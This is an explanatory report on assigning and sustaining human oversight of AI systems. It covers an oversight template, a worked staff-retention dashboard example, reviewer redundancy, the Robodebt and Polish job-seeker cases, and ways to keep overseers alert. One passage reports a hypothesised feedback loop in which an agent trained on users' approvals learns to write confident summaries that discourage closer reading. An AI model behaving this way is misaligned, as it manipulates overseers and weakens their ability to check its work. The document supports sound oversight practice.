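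Support staff also got a web page where they could update topics, specify which details the chatbot had to ask for, and log questions it had failed to answer. This gave them more control than overriding single outputs would have, because one correction to a procedure applied to every later customer. Management's priorities still shaped the choice of model, the scope of the project and the launch date, and the engineers presumably kept control of the code.

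Suksakul and colleagues found that people negotiated who had authority as they worked, depending on who knew most about the task and how far they trusted the system's output. Formal roles did not settle who decided. Human evaluation took a lot of time, so teams used it selectively, mainly when automatic measures of quality conflicted with experienced people's judgement.

Support staff gained real influence over this chatbot by negotiating, but a quieter team might have gained much less. The engineers wrote the diaries, and support staff might remember their influence differently. A third researcher and an outside expert checked the diaries, but the paper gives no figures comparing the two designs, so the evidence that the redesign succeeded depends on the engineers' account.

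### A template for assigning oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a template for writing down such arrangements. It divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs, systemic overseers watch performance across many outputs and can have the system retrained, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The organisation describes the task once, then fills in the oversight fields for each layer it uses. One example in the paper is software that scores recorded job interviews.

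| Field | What to write down | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals, risks and measurable results | Judge applicants' fit for a job without unfairly low ratings |
| AI system | Functions, data, autonomy and known failures | Transcribes interviews and scores fit from 0 to 100 percent; poor audio causes errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English |
| People doing the task | Skills, discretion, duties and intentions | A hiring manager, who chooses whom to invite and may ignore the score |
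| Organisation of the task | Reporting lines and rules | The manager answers to a group leader for quick results |
| Oversight task | Purpose, goals and ways oversight could fail | Find wrong scores and discrimination, despite many applicants and little time |
| Oversight technology | Tools, signals and their failures | Warnings about audio and transcription; a dashboard of fairness measures |
| Overseers | Skills, authority, duties and intentions | The hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers |
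| Organisation of oversight | Teams, escalation and constraints | Each layer reports problems to the others |
| Monitor | Signals to watch, and how often | Audio quality for each applicant; changes in scores between groups |
| Assess risk | How to judge the danger | Whether transcription errors make a score unsuitable |
| Decide | Rules or judgement, and a record of reasons | Everyone relies on their training and discretion |
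| Intervene | Available actions | The manager ignores a score; the technician or compliance officers stop the scoring |

While documenting the roles in this example, the researchers noticed that two appointed overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose scores fall for applicants with strong accents. The technician sees the drop but considers discrimination a matter for the compliance officer, who waits for the technician to check whether transcription errors caused it. The scoring continues, even though each has reported the problem to the other, as the template entry requires, and either could stop it.

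The entry under "Decide" does little to prevent this, because it leaves everyone to their own discretion. A more useful entry would require the technician to stop the scoring within a day if transcription errors for any group reach twice the average, so the technician would know that waiting was a breach of duty. It would also allow only the compliance officer to restart the scoring.

Small teams of the paper's co-authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it exposed gaps they might otherwise have overlooked. The template is a plausible planning aid, but its effect on errors is unknown because nobody has compared organisations that use it with organisations that don't.

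### When two people check the same output

A second reviewer should catch many of the errors that the first one misses. If two people work independently and each catch 70 percent of errors, both will miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so together they will catch 91 percent. But people sometimes make less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing.

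*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared people searching alone with pairs searching one after the other. The images imitated breast X-rays and contained few targets. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs. In the last part of the second experiment, pairs found about six of nine targets, while people working alone found about three. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole experiment, 4.3 on average compared with 1.6.

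Cymek's study did not involve AI, but Cymek reviews some earlier studies that are closer to AI oversight. In a simulated chemical plant, people who monitored automated decisions checked fewer of them when they had a partner. In one of these studies, two partners together did not check a significantly larger share of the decisions than one person working alone.

Whether the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's result may also matter. Cymek's pairs did about equally well either way. But in an earlier experiment where people had other tasks to do at the same time, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less. Most overseers at work also have other tasks, so hiding the first reviewer's answer seems safer.

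### Dividing the work on a staff-retention dashboard

Suppose a company uses software that alerts managers when an employee seems likely to resign. The software produces 400 alerts a week, based on working hours, time since the last promotion and answers to staff surveys. Nobody can know at the time whether an employee would have left, so the company counts an alert as wrong if it relies on false or irrelevant facts. For example, an employee's working hours may have fallen only because they went on parental leave.

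The company could divide the oversight as follows.

| | Developer | People manager | Human resources expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Data sources, failed data transfers and model versions | The facts behind alerts about their own staff, and whether anyone has reviewed them | All alerts and corrections, with totals by department and type of contract |
| Powers | Correct the data; return to an earlier version | Dismiss an alert; decide whether to talk to the employee | Withdraw an alert; suspend a whole type of alert |
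| Duty to act | Explain a repeated error within a week | Report false facts the same day | Suspend a type of alert if more than one in ten is wrong |
| Weekly time | Three hours | Ten minutes per alert | Ten hours |

According to Faas and colleagues, organisations typically give oversight either to experts in the field or to people trained to detect AI failures. This company needs both kinds of knowledge. The human resources expert knows that shop staff always work fewer hours in January, and the developer can find out why the software doesn't account for that.

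Managers may use an alert as a reason to talk to an employee, but the company should also bar them from using it in decisions on pay, training or promotion. Otherwise a manager might refuse training to someone the software flags as likely to leave, which would give that person a reason to leave.

If each alert takes five minutes to review, all 400 would take more than 33 hours. The expert has ten hours, which is enough for 120. Suppose 20 of the 400 are wrong and the expert recognises 60 percent of the wrong ones they see, which is in the middle of the range that experiments have found. The number of wrong alerts the expert catches then depends heavily on which alerts they review.

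| Review | Alerts reviewed | Wrong alerts among them | Wrong alerts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten hours | 120 | 6 | about 4 |
| Random, ten hours, with 90 percent detection | 120 | 6 | about 5 |
| Random, 20 hours | 240 | 12 | about 7 |
| Well selected, ten hours | 120 | 15 | 9 |
| Everything, 33 hours | 400 | 20 | 12 |

In this example, selecting alerts well catches more errors than either doubling the review time or greatly improving the expert's ability to spot errors. But it only works if the company can guess where the errors are. The expert might start with employees whose contract or hours have just changed, because their data is most likely to be out of date. If that guess is bad and the selected alerts include only three of the 20 wrong ones, the expert will catch about two, fewer than with random review.

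Reviewing a small random sample of the other 280 alerts would help test the guess. With good selection, those 280 contain five wrong alerts. If the expert reviews 20 of them each week, which takes another hour and 40 minutes, the sample will include a wrong alert about once every three weeks, and the expert will recognise one about once every five weeks. If the expert finds wrong alerts much more often than that, the selection rule needs to change, but it may take months to be sure.

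Managers might assume that the expert has checked every alert they receive, but 70 percent arrive unreviewed. The dashboard should therefore mark the alerts the expert has seen. This could make managers less careful with the marked alerts, so the mark should show what the expert checked, such as "hours and contract confirmed". The company also needs to look for resignations that the software failed to predict, which it can do fairly easily by comparing each month's leavers with earlier alerts.

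### Authority that exists only on paper

An assignment like this can fail if the organisation punishes people for using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that organisations often assume overseers know what to do and have the authority to do it, and describes several systems in which overseers did not.

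Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff formally had to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many went out without a proper check.

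The dashboard expert could lose the ten hours in the same way if the company judged the expert by the number of alerts processed. The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time, protect them from reprisals when they override a system, and train them on examples of its failures. It also wants outside auditors to check how overseers work as well as how the software performs. The supplier can't provide some of this, such as ten free hours in an employee's week, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act leaves the organisation of oversight to the deployer.

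Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an organisation should name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest a result before anyone relies on it. This work should count as part of the job, with its own time and training. Organisations should also make access to the supplier's records a condition of adopting a system, because a supplier may be less cooperative after something has gone wrong.

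Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tested how well agents handled ordinary research tasks, including labelling the phases of a fly's steps. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the fly's movement. Passi and Singh want organisations to record such failures as incidents, alongside security breaches. A compliance officer would be unlikely to notice this one, so there is good reason to give a biologist the power to contest the result. The recommendations are arguments from fieldwork, and the researchers did not test whether organisations that followed them caught more errors.

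### Keeping overseers alert

Even an overseer with time and authority can lose concentration. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skills it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage closer reading.

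Their paper collects countermeasures from earlier research and adds a few new ones. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Measure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at the moment of decision | Overseers record their own view before they see the AI's | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
| Choosing what people must approve | Software checks simple rules first, and people review related actions in one batch | Developers report that it helps, but measured effects on errors are scarce |
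| Monitoring of overseers | Planted errors; warnings when reviews become much shorter | Airport security uses planted items; two of the proposals for AI are new and untested |
| Training and practice | Examples of failures; regular work without the AI | Exposure to failures reduced automation bias in research that the EDPS cites; regular unaided practice is mainly an argument |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Older research on fatigue and automation, applied here to AI |
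| Roles and incentives | Overseers don't benefit from approving; no targets for volume | Argued for, with support from cases such as Robodebt |

Mitchell and colleagues advise organisations to combine these measures. Some, such as breaks and planted errors, work even when overseers don't notice that their attention is slipping. Airport scanners, for example, insert images of fictional weapons among the images of real luggage, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them.

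The company with the dashboard could add five alerts about invented employees to the 120 that the expert reviews each week. An expert who recognises 60 percent of errors should catch three of the five on average. But in about 9 percent of weeks they would catch one or none by chance, so the company would have to combine several weeks' results before drawing any conclusion. The planted alerts would also take up 25 minutes of the expert's ten hours, and they would test only the errors that someone thought to invent.

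Monitoring overseers is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people tend to adapt to whatever their employer measures. If a short review triggers a warning, a reviewer can leave the alert open for longer without examining it. The paper does not settle how to handle this. Organisations could use the results only to prompt a break or more training, and keep them out of the reviewer's appraisal.

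Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that users will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is already under way. However, part of their evidence for a lasting decline is thin, such as the personal accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The colonoscopy research is mixed. Doctors in the Polish study found fewer growths without AI after their clinics had adopted it, but the later Norwegian trial found no significant lasting loss once doctors had stopped using it.

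They partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Better tools help, but they don't eliminate the fatigue of a long session or make an unqualified reviewer competent. Passi co-wrote this paper as well as *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

### Consulting staff about their oversight roles

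The people who will do the checking often know which parts of a plan won't work. The EDPS recommends giving workers' representatives a say in the design of systems that manage or hire people. In a case study from the CIPD, the UK's professional body for human resources, a bank with more than 26,000 employees invited seven software developers to a workshop about its AI coding assistant. Outside researchers ran the workshop so that participants would speak freely.

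The developers wanted informed consultation, strong employment protections and thorough training. They also asked whether the bank would start to measure output in lines of code. Senior developers write less code and spend more time fixing it and mentoring colleagues, so this measure would make them look unproductive. It would also discourage careful review, which can take an afternoon and leave fewer lines of code. Participants worried that junior developers would rely too much on the assistant because they didn't yet know enough to challenge it.

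The bank set up two programmes in response. One was to help developers learn from each other, for example by having experienced colleagues coach juniors, and the other was to train managers to support teams that spend more time on code review. The CIPD reports no decision on how the bank would measure performance, one of the developers' main concerns, and no data on whether reviews improved. The case shows that consultation can reveal problems, but evidence from seven people at one bank is too limited to show that it makes oversight more effective.

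Staff at the company with the dashboard might point out that colleagues will stop answering surveys honestly once they learn that their answers feed into resignation alerts. The expert might object to spending ten hours a week on repetitive checks without hearing what happened next. The SMART model of work design helps organisations anticipate complaints like the expert's.

The people a system assesses can also help. The EDPS suggests giving them simple ways to report errors and telling them what changed as a result. An employee would know at once that their hours fell because of parental leave, but a manager may find it awkward to tell them that software has predicted their resignation. The company could avoid this by letting all employees see and correct their data, whether or not they have triggered an alert.

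### The cost of safeguards and the limits of review

Every safeguard takes time, and the benefit can be small. With good selection, the dashboard expert spends ten hours to catch nine wrong alerts, or more than an hour for each. An expert who also misjudges 10 percent of the correct alerts will withdraw about ten of those. If a wrong alert leads only to an unnecessary chat, the company may reasonably decide that the review takes too much effort. If a wrong alert could prevent someone's promotion, an hour is well spent, but forbidding managers to use alerts in promotion decisions would take less effort.

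The best use of extra review time depends on how the company chooses which alerts to review. Suppose it has another ten hours. If the expert picks alerts at random, reviewing another 120 would catch about four more errors, while having a second person independently review the first 120 would catch only one or two more. If the first 120 were selected well, the second reviewer would catch about four more errors, because most of the wrong alerts are in the selected set, and reviewing another 120 from the remainder would catch about one. Social loafing would reduce the second reviewer's contribution in both cases.

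Removing the cause of an error saves more time than catching the error every week. Software teams with layered supervision do this by using automatic checks for anything someone can state as a rule. If ten of the 20 wrong alerts involve employees on parental leave, the developer can exclude people on leave, and nobody has to review those alerts again.

A more basic objection is that organisations can use human review as an excuse to deploy systems that aren't good enough. The EDPS warns that organisations may test software less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes. It argues that lawmakers should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them, and that organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. If a system scores applicants' character from their facial expressions, a reviewer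 can't correct the score because no correct score exists.

Human review may also be too slow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems in which many agents interact, and suggests that these systems may need limits built in before use. Passi and Singh, however, hold that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. Both can be right. If a task needs effective oversight that nobody can provide, the organisation should not delegate it to an agent.

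The template has no field for this decision because it is meant for systems the organisation already intends to use. A company could add one for the number of errors that will remain after oversight. Even with good selection, 11 of the dashboard's 20 wrong alerts each week still reach managers. If the company would not accept those 11, it should improve the software or restrict its use before assigning anyone to oversee it.
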